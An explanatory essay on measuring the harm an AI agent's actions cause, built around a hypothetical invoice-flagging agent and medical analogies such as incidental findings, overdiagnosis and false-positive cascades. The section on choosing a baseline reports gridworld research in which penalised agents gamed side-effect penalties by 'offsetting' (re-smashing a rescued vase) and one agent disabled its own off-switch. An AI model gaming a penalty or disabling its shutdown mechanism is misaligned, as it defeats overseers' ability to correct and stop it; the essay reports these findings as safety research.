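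Adding up harms still leaves out who bears them. Beckers and colleagues propose naming in advance the groups that should not suffer disproportionately, then adding a penalty if a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Suppose a year of flags saves a company $20,000 and costs its 400 suppliers $5,000 in overdraft fees, all of it borne by ten small firms that bill a fixed monthly sum. The company could compensate them all and still be $15,000 ahead. The average cost per supplier is $12.50, but for those ten firms it is $500, which may be enough to make one of them miss its payroll. Data cannot determine how large the margin and the penalty should be, so setting them requires judgement.

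### What the data can show

All these definitions compare what happened to a person with something nobody observed. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that even an ideal randomised trial generally cannot identify how many people a treatment harms in the counterfactual sense, because no patient both receives the treatment and goes without it. A trial of either the mild or the drastic treatment would show 80% survival, against 50% for untreated patients.

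A trial still limits how large the harm can be. Of every 100 treated patients 20 die, and anywhere from none to all of those 20 would have lived untreated. The harm from either treatment is therefore between 0 and 20 per 100, and the true figures of 0 and 10 both fit. The trial gives a single figure only for the average effect, which is the number saved minus the number harmed, or 30 per 100. For the same reason, the dose calculation for aripiprazole needs more than trial data and relies on an assumed model of how one patient would respond to different doses.

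Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative called interventionist harm, in which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. An experiment can establish this. They say they promote neither definition, but they warn that if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, in general "more people will die". For example, if a treatment saves 15 people in 100 and kills 10 who would have lived, a policymaker who counts each death it causes twice will withhold it, and five more people in every 100 will die. Defenders of the counterfactual approach can answer that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. But normally nobody can check afterwards which deaths the doctor caused and which the doctor failed to prevent. Sarvet and Stensrud want policymakers to know that a policy based on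 counterfactual harm commits everyone under it to assumptions that no observation can confirm or refute.

The dispute has since narrowed somewhat. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argued that people will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings whether they accept or reject counterfactual definitions of harm.

An evaluator of agents can sometimes measure individual harm more precisely than a doctor can. The upper and lower limits on individual harm meet when the outcome without the action is certain. If a company always pays unflagged invoices on time, the flag caused the harm whenever a flagged invoice is paid late. If software responds to the flag, the evaluator can run a copy of it on the same invoice with and without the flag and observe both outcomes. For the clerk and the purchasing manager, the evaluator must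 use averages, for example by withholding a random share of flags, or comparison groups like those that medical researchers build from patient records.

Measuring how much of the harm came through the responders is harder still. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, divide the share of people an intervention harms into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate event. They show that the total can be misleading. In one constructed population, the direct path harms half the people and the indirect path offsets that harm, while the reverse happens to the other half, so nobody is worse off overall even though each path harms half the population. A flag might have similarly offsetting effects if its hold delays some payments that the clerk then hurries through, while other suppliers escape the hold but lose time to the clerk's questions. Even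 a randomised trial cannot determine the exact size of either part, but Yan and colleagues derive the tightest bounds the data allow, and information about each individual narrows them.

An evaluator also cannot learn from an agent's behaviour alone how much harm it expected to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that different internal models of the world can produce the same observed behaviour but different predictions of harm, so the evaluator can only put bounds on the harm the agent expected.

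### Choosing a baseline for an agent

The baseline is the course of events with which one compares the actual outcome. AI researchers studied the choice closely between 2018 and 2020, in work on impact measures. Their aim was to train an agent to do its task without needless damage, by subtracting from its reward a penalty for changing the world. In the notation of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

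$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* the actual state of the world, *s*′ the baseline state, *d* a measure of the distance between them and *β* the weight of the penalty. The distance did not measure harm to anybody. One version measured how many states of the world the agent could no longer bring about, and another how far its ability to pursue a range of other goals had changed. The experiments took place in tiny simulated grids, but the faults they exposed in each baseline are easy to recognise in an office.

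The obvious baseline is the state of the world before the agent started, but the world also changes without the agent. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With either of the two distance measures just described, an agent penalised for changes from the starting state took the dish off the belt, so the customer couldn't eat it.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using it stopped the interference but led to a different problem. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it reaches the end and smashes. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a departure from that baseline for as long as it stays intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt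 to smash. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, taking the agent's earlier actions as given. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to undo the rescue.

But stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent places an intact vase on the belt. One step later, the vase is still whole in both the actual world and the baseline, so there is little or nothing to penalise. When it smashes two steps after that, it smashes in the baseline too, because the vase was already on the belt when that baseline began, so the breakage never appears as a difference. The remedy is to run both branches forward from the moment of the action, with the agent doing nothing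 further in either, and compare the outcomes. The vase then smashes only in the branch where the agent placed it on the belt.

Turner and colleagues showed how much this can matter with an agent that could disable its own off-switch. Comparing the two branches after one step gave a penalty of 1 for disabling it, while comparison with an actual shutdown would have given 250 at the discount rate they used. The version that looked one step ahead disabled the switch. The version that ran the branches forward left it alone, and was the only one of the seven they tested that passed all five grids.

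Running the branches forward also has limits. Turner and colleagues compared the branches at one later moment. Krakovna and colleagues noted that this misses anything that happens afterwards, so they added up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight. Both teams also gave their agents a perfect model of the grid. In the invoice case, running the branches forward requires knowing what the clerk and the purchasing manager would do, which is what an evaluator is trying to find out.

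Doing nothing can also be a misleading baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as harm. They suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one for every task.

Vika Krakovna's 2020 post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, pointed out that a baseline that removes the incentive to offset also removes the incentive to stop a delayed harm already under way. Once the invoice agent has raised a mistaken flag, for instance, leaving it in place counts as doing nothing, and withdrawing it can count as a new disturbance. By the time of her 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna had also worked on measuring side effects by the agent's ability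 to carry out future tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the penalty of Turner and colleagues to arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

An evaluator who only measures harm doesn't have to worry about offsetting, since measurement gives the agent no incentive to offset. That changes if developers use the measurement as a training reward, as they already do with verifiers' verdicts.

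### One flag, five comparisons

Suppose the company paid the cleaning firm's March bill 24 days late. In the same month, the finance director delayed every supplier payment by ten days for reasons unrelated to the agent. Before the company had the agent, a clerk checked invoices by hand and would have queried this one too, adding four days. If the agent had been switched off and not replaced, nobody would have read the invoice until the firm complained, and the payment would have been 30 days late.

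| Baseline | Lateness in the comparison | Delay charged to the flag |
|---|---|---|
| State before the task | None | 24 days |
| Agent switched off | 30 days | None |
| Clerk's usual practice | 14 days | 10 days |
| Invoice passed on, compared one moment later | None yet in either case | None |
| Invoice passed on, followed until payment | 10 days | 14 days |

The first comparison makes the agent responsible for the finance director's decision. Comparing with the agent switched off repeats the problem in the winding road example. An unread invoice is already a bad outcome, so the flag even appears to have got the firm its money six days sooner. Comparing the records just before and just after the flag shows one changed entry and no harm. A verifier that inspects the final state of a run finds roughly the same thing.

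To judge whether this flag was worth raising, the evaluator should use the last comparison, because passing the invoice on was the agent's real alternative and the delay only shows up if someone follows both branches to payment. A company deciding whether to keep the agent or go back to the clerk needs the comparison with usual practice, but that comparison can miss harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor has done no harm, however ill the patient becomes. Similarly, an agent that copied the clerk exactly would be recorded as causing no delay, even though the cleaning firm would still wait four extra days for its money.

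## Incidental findings and overdiagnosis

The flag on the cleaning firm's March invoice was a wrong answer to a question the company had asked. A chain of harm can also start from a correct answer, as in what doctors call overdiagnosis, or from an answer to a question nobody asked, which they call an incidental finding.

An incidental finding is a result that calls for a decision but is unrelated to the reason for looking. *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings* (Scott, Slavotinek and Glasziou, 2023) gives the example of a CT scan ordered to look for a blood clot in the lungs, where the radiologist sees no clot but reports a small lump. Doctors call such an unexpected mass an incidentaloma. A false positive is an alarm about a condition that is absent, such as the falsely low haemoglobin reading that led doctors to treat a patient for bleeding that wasn't there. Overdiagnosis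 is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm, such as a tiny thyroid cancer in someone who would have died of old age without noticing it.

A result can fit more than one of these terms. The mass on the Denver hernia patient's chest X-ray was incidental, because the doctors were preparing for surgery, and a false positive, because a CT scan showed a clean lung. But no result can be both a false positive and an overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed condition is actually present.

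The invoice agent could produce all three. Its flag on the March bill was a false positive. If it notices while comparing bills that the cleaning firm's tax form has expired, that is an incidental finding. If it correctly flags a duplicate that the payment software would have rejected anyway for repeating an invoice number, the flag resembles an overdiagnosis, because the duplicate would never have cost the company anything.

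Overdiagnosis is the hardest of the three to observe. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can know whether it would have caused trouble, so researchers must infer overdiagnosis from what happens to whole populations.

### How often scans turn something up

Scott and colleagues estimate that 15–30% of all diagnostic imaging tests, and 20–40% of CT and MRI scans, show incidentalomas. In one emergency department, a quarter of the scans for clots in the lungs showed an unrelated lump or enlarged gland, while a tenth showed a clot. Other studies suggest that at least 85% of such lung lumps are benign.

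Much of the variation in published rates comes from what researchers count. One review that counted every reported finding on brain MRI found a rate of 22%. Gibson, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging*, counted only findings that might indicate a threat to life, a major body function or quality of life, and found a rate of 1.4%. The broader review also included patients with symptoms and used a different statistical method, but Gibson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the definition. For scans of the brain and body together, they estimated that 3.9% of people without symptoms have a potentially serious finding, or 12.8% if findings of uncertain seriousness are included. Results varied widely across the pooled studies, and the 95% confidence interval around the 3.9% runs from 0.4% to 27.1%.

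Who reads the scan also matters. In *Incidental findings associated with MRI of the hand and wrist*, Beese, Gurung and colleagues (2025) examined 2,138 reports from one British hospital. They found incidental findings in 22.9% of scans and findings that needed further action in 3.1%. The rate of findings that needed further action was 5.4% when a trainee wrote the report and a consultant reviewed it, against 2.7% when a consultant worked alone. Beese and colleagues suggest that trainees may report things that experienced consultants would consider irrelevant. Of the 91 findings that led to further action, three were malignant.

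It is less clear how many potentially serious findings turn out to be serious. Gibson and colleagues found only five studies with systematic follow-up, covering 234 people in total. Of these, 48 (about one in five) had a serious final diagnosis, but 117 had no settled diagnosis, mostly because doctors in one large Dutch study had chosen to wait and see. Among those with a settled diagnosis, 41% had something serious. The one-in-five figure is therefore a poor guide to how many findings doctors could safely have ignored.

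### Two ways of reporting the same scans

UK Biobank, a research project that follows half a million British volunteers, is scanning 100,000 of them. Its staff had to decide what to tell participants about abnormalities the researchers were not looking for. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared two rules on the first 1,000 people scanned. Under the narrow rule, the radiographers operating the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist checked the flagged images. Under the broad rule, a radiologist read every image. The two groups worked at the same time without knowing each other's opinions.

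| Among the same 1,000 people | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Had a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Final diagnosis was serious | 5 | 21 |
| Final diagnosis was not serious, or remained uncertain | 13 | 158 |

The broad rule picked up 16 more people with serious conditions and 145 more without, or about nine for each serious case. Gibson and colleagues call the non-serious cases false positives, although many of these people did have something, such as a benign lump or a condition their doctor already knew about.

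UK Biobank wrote to all 179 people and their family doctors. Of the 170 with follow-up data, 153 had a medical assessment, including 134 who had more imaging and 109 who saw a specialist. Twenty-three had an invasive procedure or operation, and 12 of those had nothing serious. Because nine in ten people were assessed, the number of cascades depended almost entirely on how many people UK Biobank told. The people and scans were the same under both rules, so the reporting rule alone would have changed the number of cascades about tenfold.

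The narrow rule later gave similar results. In *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses*, Gibson, Nolan and colleagues (2019) reported that it produced findings in 1.6% of the next 6,334 people and that 31.7% of those findings were serious.

UK Biobank kept the narrow rule. The decision was not easy, because the 16 people the rule would have missed in the first thousand included three with lung tumours and three with a bulge in the aorta, the body's main artery. Gibson and colleagues argue that a needless procedure makes a participant worse off, whereas an unreported disease leaves them no worse off than before the scan. They also point out that nobody knows how much the 16 gained from an earlier diagnosis. One participant with a serious condition felt "mugged by medical technology" and wrote of a serious risk of dying during surgery.

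Their argument takes the participant's state before the scan as the baseline. Whether failing to report a finding counts as harm also depends on what the person could expect. UK Biobank tells volunteers that the scan is not a health check. A hospital patient can reasonably expect a radiologist to read the whole image, so failing to report the same finding there could count as harm.

Of the 145 participants who answered, 142 were glad to have been told about their incidental findings, but only 37% of participants thought that people should always be told. Family doctors judged that 51 of 86 patients had benefited on balance and 35 had been worse off. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* (Luu, Sergeant and colleagues, 2021), a Canadian study that reported only severe abnormalities, found that half of those who learned of a finding felt more stress, while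 3% said it had worsened their quality of life.

### What American doctors reported

UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly healthy people taking part in research. The broadest evidence from ordinary practice is the 2019 survey by Ganguli and colleagues, who invited 991 American internists and analysed 376 completed questionnaires, weighted to represent the profession nationally. Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen a cascade after an incidental finding. Most had seen a cascade uncover something important that doctors could act on (90.9%), and most had seen one that did not (94.4%). Fruitless cascades were more frequent, with 31.1% of doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 14.8% who saw a useful one that often.

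Asked about harm to patients, 68.4% of the doctors reported psychological harm, 57.5% a financial burden and 15.6% physical harm. These are percentages of doctors, and a doctor who had seen one injury counts the same as one who had seen ten, so 15.6% is not the share of cascades that cause physical harm.

Useful cascades also caused harm. Ganguli and colleagues asked each doctor about their most recent cascade, and the doctors reported harm to the patient or to themselves in 81.8% of those that led to an important finding and 86.5% of those that did not. The figures are so high partly because harm to the doctor included frustration and wasted time.

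The doctors answered from memory, which probably favours dramatic cases. As Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, that would inflate both the share of cascades that found something important and the share that did harm, so the survey cannot show whether cascades do more good than harm. Studies of insurance claims, covered in a later section, don't depend on memory.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

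In 1999 South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines, and many offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. In *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had risen 15-fold in about two decades, while the death rate from the disease had stayed flat.

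*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients and found that thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2008. Tumours under 20 millimetres accounted for 94.4% of the rise. The rate of tumours of 30 millimetres or more that doctors found through symptoms did not change. A real increase in the disease should have produced more of these large tumours, and they should eventually have become rarer if early surgery had been removing tumours that were about to grow.

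These diagnoses were correct but still did harm. According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, virtually all the tumours were papillary cancers, most of which never cause symptoms. Nearly every patient was treated, and about two-thirds had radical surgery and needed hormone replacement for life. Among more than 15,000 patients who had surgery, 11% were left with underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood, and 2% with a paralysed vocal cord. Welch wants doctors to discourage early detection of thyroid cancer and to leave alone most small thyroid lumps they happen to find on other scans.

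An evaluator who checked each Korean diagnosis against the tissue the surgeon removed would have rated the scans and biopsies as highly accurate. A more accurate scanner would have increased the harm by finding more small tumours. Accuracy scores compare a result with the facts at the time, but the harm from overdiagnosis depends on what would have happened later without the result. Similarly, checking flags against a list of true duplicates doesn't show whether a correct flag was worth raising.

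Not everyone accepts that overdiagnosis explains the whole rise. Park and colleagues cite American research in which large tumours had also become more common. After South Korea cut back, diagnoses fell from 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, and according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, mortality did not fluctuate over the period. But Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients and found that deaths from thyroid cancer rose from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years among those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They suggest that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous cases.

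Some of that increase is arithmetic, because when doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the remaining patients are sicker on average and the death rate per patient rises even if no more people die. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, diagnoses fell by a little under half, which would roughly double the rate at most, but the actual rise was more than threefold. Shorter follow-up of recent patients may explain part of the rest, because people with very advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis. Some cases may also have been missed. No randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works, according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review.

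### Can information hurt if people are free to ignore it?

A natural objection is that a scan only supplies information, and a doctor who considers a finding unimportant can leave it alone. This argument has a rigorous form. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, a person about to make a decision cannot expect to do worse by first looking at free information. Write *a* for an action, *U*(*a*) for how well it turns out and *e* for each result that looking might produce. Then

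$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of the best action chosen without seeing the result. The left-hand side is the average value of the best action chosen after seeing it. After any result, the person can still do what they would have done without it, so their best choice is never worse in expectation. The theorem concerns the average over all results, so a particular result can still mislead.

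Applied to a patient's scan, the argument needs four premises:

1. Looking costs nothing in money, time or attention.
2. Every earlier option remains open and would turn out just as it would have before, including the option of carrying on as if nobody had looked.
3. The person deciding judges the new probabilities correctly and picks the action with the highest expected value.
4. The person deciding wants what is best for the patient. Good's proof concerns only the decision-maker's own aims, so this has to be added before the conclusion covers anyone else.

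Suppose that one lump in ten is dangerous, and that surgery adds five years of life if the lump is dangerous and takes away one year if it isn't. If a doctor knows only that a lump exists, operating changes the patient's life expectancy by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 years. Under Good's conditions, the doctor leaves the lump alone and the scan does no harm. If the doctor feels unable to leave it alone and operates, each scan that shows a lump shortens the patient's life by 0.4 years on average.

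In the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, the reasons doctors gave for follow-up suggest that many don't feel free to leave a finding alone. The most common reason was that the finding seemed clinically important, which is consistent with Good's argument if the doctors judged the risk well. Scott and colleagues doubt that doctors always do, and list inaccurate estimates of disease risk and a tendency to discount later harms among the causes of excessive follow-up.

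But 43.7% cited the norms of their practice or community, and 30.8% worried about being sued. Before a scan, a doctor runs no legal risk by failing to investigate a lump that nobody knows about. Once the lump is in a written report, doing nothing can lead to a lawsuit. The doctor can still do nothing, but the consequences are now different, contrary to the premise that earlier options remain as they were. Among the surveyed doctors who had ever faced a malpractice suit, 11.4% had been sued over missed follow-up of an incidental finding. They make up only about 2% of the whole sample, but doctors who have never been sued can also fear a lawsuit. That fear also separates the doctor's interests from the patient's, because a further test protects the doctor but the patient has to undergo it.

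About a fifth of the doctors followed up because the patient asked, and about a fifth because another physician advised it. By then several people knew about the finding, so one person's willingness to ignore it was no longer enough to prevent follow-up. Patients find it hard to ignore a cancer. In 2014, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York offered people with small thyroid tumours regular scans instead of surgery, and few accepted.

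The survey is a limited test of Good's premises. Doctors could give several reasons at once, and Ganguli and colleagues did not establish what each doctor would have done without the fear or the norm. The answers show that the premises often fail, but not how many cascades would disappear if the premises held.

None of this refutes Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information has no downside of its own. A doctor who foresees the pressure to follow up can count that pressure as a downside of the test. It can then be rational not to order the test, even though the result would contain true information.

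### The case for collecting more and responding better

If the damage comes from the response to findings, one remedy is to keep looking for them but respond differently. Most of the recommendations by Scott and colleagues do this. They want radiologists to use models that combine a lump's features with the patient's risk factors, to say so when a finding is probably benign, and to agree with other specialists on how to handle each type of finding. In one project on ovarian cysts, such an agreement raised adherence to guidelines from 50% to 80% and cut excessive follow-up from 34% of cases to 10%.

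South Korean surgeons also changed how they treated thyroid cancer, so the same diagnosis led to less harm. By 2018, according to Kim and colleagues, 56.6% of thyroid cancer operations left part of the gland in place, which Welch says nearly eliminates the risk to the parathyroid glands.

Collecting less also has a drawback, because doctors can't learn which findings are safe to ignore unless someone records them and follows the patients. Few long-term studies have followed untreated incidentalomas, so Scott and colleagues want clinical trials that involve imaging to report what happened to people with incidental findings. Luu and colleagues attribute to Phillips and others an ethical argument that researchers should review every scan and report everything, because review is cheap, participants want the results, and the information seldom does much harm and may do great good.

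However, written guidance doesn't always reduce follow-up. Ganguli and colleagues warn that some guidelines lead radiologists to recommend more follow-up than they otherwise would. Scott and colleagues note that reports calling a pancreatic cyst "likely benign" still often advise further scans. Of the surveyed doctors, 53.2% knew of no guideline for their latest case. Specialists have to improve the response to each type of finding separately, and until they do, each additional finding is likely to start another cascade.

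The better policy depends largely on who controls the response to a finding. A hospital that employs both the radiologists and the doctors who act on their reports can reasonably look for more, because it also decides what happens next. UK Biobank had a good reason to report less, because it sent participants back to their own family doctors and controlled only what it reported.

### An agent that reports what nobody asked about

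Radiologists have begun to face this problem with AI. The ACR Bulletin (2023), published by the American College of Radiology, describes how several AI programs run on one hospital scan can find things that nobody suspected. Too many false alarms could wear out the radiologists who check them or lead to tests that do more harm than good. Specialists at Emory University agreed that a physician should review every incidental finding in current patients, but thought this might not be feasible for large archives of old scans. They could not agree on whether findings that a radiologist had rejected should stay in the patient's record.

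The invoice agent might raise the same difficulty if it is asked to mention anything unusual. It might remark that one supplier's tax form has expired, that another changed its bank account last week, or that two suppliers share a telephone number. Every remark may be true, and the one about the bank account might expose a fraud. Each remark is locally benign because it does not itself make or stop a payment.

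The designer's argument that the clerk can always ignore the remarks would rely on the same premises as the argument about scans. Reading a hundred remarks a day takes time. A clerk who ignores a written warning about a bank account that later proves fraudulent will have to explain that to the auditors, but usually won't have to explain holding a payment without good reason. If the payment software holds any invoice that carries a remark, the clerk may never get the chance to ignore the remark.

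The company could have the agent record everything but report only what passes a second check. UK Biobank's narrow rule included such a check. Radiographers flagged 66 people, and radiologists dismissed 48 of the cases before anyone wrote to a participant. The agent's unreported remarks would stay in a log, where an evaluator could study them without prompting a clerk to act. Someone would have to decide, as at Emory, who may see the log and for how long.

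An evaluator can choose between a narrow and a broad reporting rule by applying both to the same invoices and counting how much follow-up each causes and how many of its reports mattered. This requires someone to investigate everything the broad rule reports for a sample of invoices. UK Biobank knew that its narrow rule had missed 16 serious conditions only because it had followed up all 179 people. A company that tried only the narrow rule would see fewer held payments and supplier complaints, but could not tell which frauds the agent had noticed and left out.

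## False positives and the growth of follow-up chains

An agent that seldom errs can still raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. The harm from those alarms depends on how many there are and on what people and programs do after each one.

### How many flags are true

The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those cases that raise an alarm. Specificity, *c*, is the share of cases without the condition that raise no alarm. True alarms make up a fraction *sp* of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). The share of alarms that are true, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is therefore

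$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 50 (0.5%) are duplicates. The invoice agent has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 47.5 of the duplicates on average. Its specificity is 97%, so it also flags 3% of the 9,950 legitimate invoices, or 298.5 on average. About 299 of the 346 flags are therefore false.

The agent's "false positive rate" could mean either the 3% of legitimate invoices that it flags or the 86% of its flags that are wrong. The 86% figure is the relevant one for the clerk, who handles only the flags. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the agent classifies about 97% of the invoices correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.5%.

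| | True flags | False flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 47.5 | 298.5 | 13.7% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 50 | 298.5 | 14.3% |
| Specificity of 99.7% | 47.5 | 29.9 | 61.4% |
| Duplicates are 5% of invoices | 475 | 285 | 62.5% |

The clerk's workload falls a great deal if the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes on legitimate invoices or checks only suppliers who often bill twice, but it hardly changes if the agent catches every duplicate.

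The last row also shows how an ordinary test can mislead. If a tester uses 200 invoices, half of them duplicates, the same agent will raise about 95 true flags and three false ones. That makes 97% of its flags correct in the test, compared with 14% at the company that buys it.

### Checking the same supplier every month

A supplier that sends a legitimate bill every month gives the agent twelve chances a year to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* checks is

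$$1-c^{\,n}$$

With a specificity of 97%, that comes to 31% after a year and 67% after three.

False flags on the cleaning firm's invoices are unlikely to be independent. Its bill has the same amount and wording every month, so whatever led the agent to flag the March invoice will probably lead it to flag April's. In the extreme case, the agent wrongly flags the same 3% of suppliers every month and no others. A given supplier then still has a 3% chance of getting a false flag during the year, but each flagged supplier gets twelve.

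Whether mistakes are independent or repeated, the total is 36 false flags a year for every 100 suppliers. Independent mistakes are spread over many firms, most of which can wait a few days for one payment, while repeated mistakes fall on a few firms that may not survive a year of late payments. An evaluator can tell which pattern applies by counting flags per supplier as well as in total.

### From one alarm to a chain

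Suppose that every event in a chain, starting with the flag, prompts *m* further events on average. The flag leads to *m* events at the next step, *m*² at the step after that, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, counting the flag itself, is

$$1+m+m^2+m^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

One flag yields two events on average when *m* is 0.5 (the flag and one follow-up) and ten when *m* is 0.9. The 299 false flags would therefore cause about 299 follow-up events in a company where *m* is 0.5 and about 2,700 in a company where it is 0.9, although both use the same agent. If *m* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the model stops it, such as clerks running out of time.

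Small errors in estimating *m*, the average number of further events each event prompts, matter much more when *m* is high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total from 2 events to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Chains also vary widely in length around the average. If each event prompts either one more event or none, and *m* is 0.9, then one flag in ten leads to nothing further, while about one in eight starts a chain of more than 20 events. Someone who follows up only five or six flags could easily miss the long chains.

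The model assumes that *m* stays the same at every step and that chains do not affect one another. Neither assumption held for the March invoice. The clerk had a queue, so every flag slowed the handling of the others, and the manager's suspension spread the damage far more than the clerk's query did.

A count of events is a poor measure of harm because a few events can cause most of the harm. Suppose there are about 300 false flags. Each costs $5 of a clerk's time, and one in a hundred also leads to a suspension that costs the supplier $2,000. The clerks' time comes to about $1,500 and the three suspensions to about $6,000. An evaluator who only counted events might well set the suspensions aside as rare exceptions.

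The expected harm from false alarms among *N* cases is

$$N(1-p)\times(1-c)\times h$$

where *h* is the average harm done by the whole chain after one false alarm. The three factors are the volume of legitimate cases, the error rate and the response. (Correct alarms can also do harm, as overdiagnosis does, and need a separate term.) Halving any factor halves the harm, but different people usually control them. A developer can improve the error rate, while the company decides how many invoices the agent reads and what its payment software does with a flag.

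### What a second check does

One way to limit the response is to confirm each flag before anyone acts on it. Suppose a second program with the same sensitivity and specificity reviews the 346 flags. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about 45 true flags and nine false ones remain, and the share of true flags rises from 14% to 83%. But if the second program is a copy of the same model reading the same two invoices, it may repeat every mistake and remove no flags. If half the false flags concern fixed monthly bills that both programs wrongly flag, about 154 false flags remain, and only 23% of the remaining flags are true. A check that uses different evidence, such as the supplier's contract, is more useful than a second review of the same evidence.

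A check is also an event in the chain and can raise questions of its own, as the Denver hernia patient's first CT scan did. To see when checking shortens a chain, write *F* for the expected number of follow-up events after an unchecked flag, which is *m*/(1 − *m*). Suppose each check leaves an average of *r* matters open, counting both flags it fails to clear and new questions it raises, and that people then pursue each of these as they would have pursued the original flag. The expected follow-up becomes

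$$1+rF$$

When *r* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, checking reduces the follow-up from 9 events to 3.7. When *m* is 0.5, the same check increases it from 1 event to 1.3. The check may still be worthwhile if it is a one-minute look at a contract that sometimes prevents a suspension.

### Screening for cancer

A high share of false alarms doesn't always make a test harmful on balance. The National Lung Screening Trial tested CT scans on people at high risk of lung cancer. In I.M. Matters' *'Incidentalomas' may prove challenging to manage* (2015), Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, said the trial had shown that screening reduces deaths from the disease by 20%. But about 97% of the people with positive scans had false positives.

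Brawley added that a small percentage of the patients who had follow-up diagnostic tests suffered serious complications, including hospital stays and deaths. Lung screening thus produced many false alarms, but the worst physical harm came from the follow-up tests after a few of them.

Newer tests look for many cancers at once. In principle this should reduce false alarms, because one test has one false-alarm rate, whereas the rates of separate tests for each cancer add up. NHS-Galleri, the first large randomised trial of such a test, recruited more than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England. All of them gave three blood samples over two years and had the usual screening, but only half, the test group, had their blood checked with Galleri, which looks for a signal that many cancers share.

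The trial's first full results, reported in 2026, showed that it missed its main goal of reducing the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives the rate of these diagnoses in the test group as 1.03 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). Diagnoses at stage 4, the most advanced, did fall. Among 12 cancers that tend to grow quickly, there were 9% fewer stage 4 diagnoses in the first round of testing, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third.

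The test also changed how doctors found cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*, screening found 1,173 cancers in the test group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883. But the test group had only 237 more cancers in total (3,637 against 3,400), because doctors found about 646 fewer in other ways, such as through symptoms or emergency visits. This suggests that most of the extra cancers screening found would have been diagnosed during the trial anyway. The other 237 may be dangerous tumours that screening caught early, harmless ones that nobody needed to find, or a mixture.

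These figures measure the test's benefits and provide little information about follow-up chains. The trial's organisers describe the test as safe, but they have not yet reported whether positive results made people anxious or how much work the test created for the health service. They also plan to examine deaths from cancer in a few years. Until then, the trial cannot show whether the gains at stage 4 outweigh the harm from responding to false alarms.

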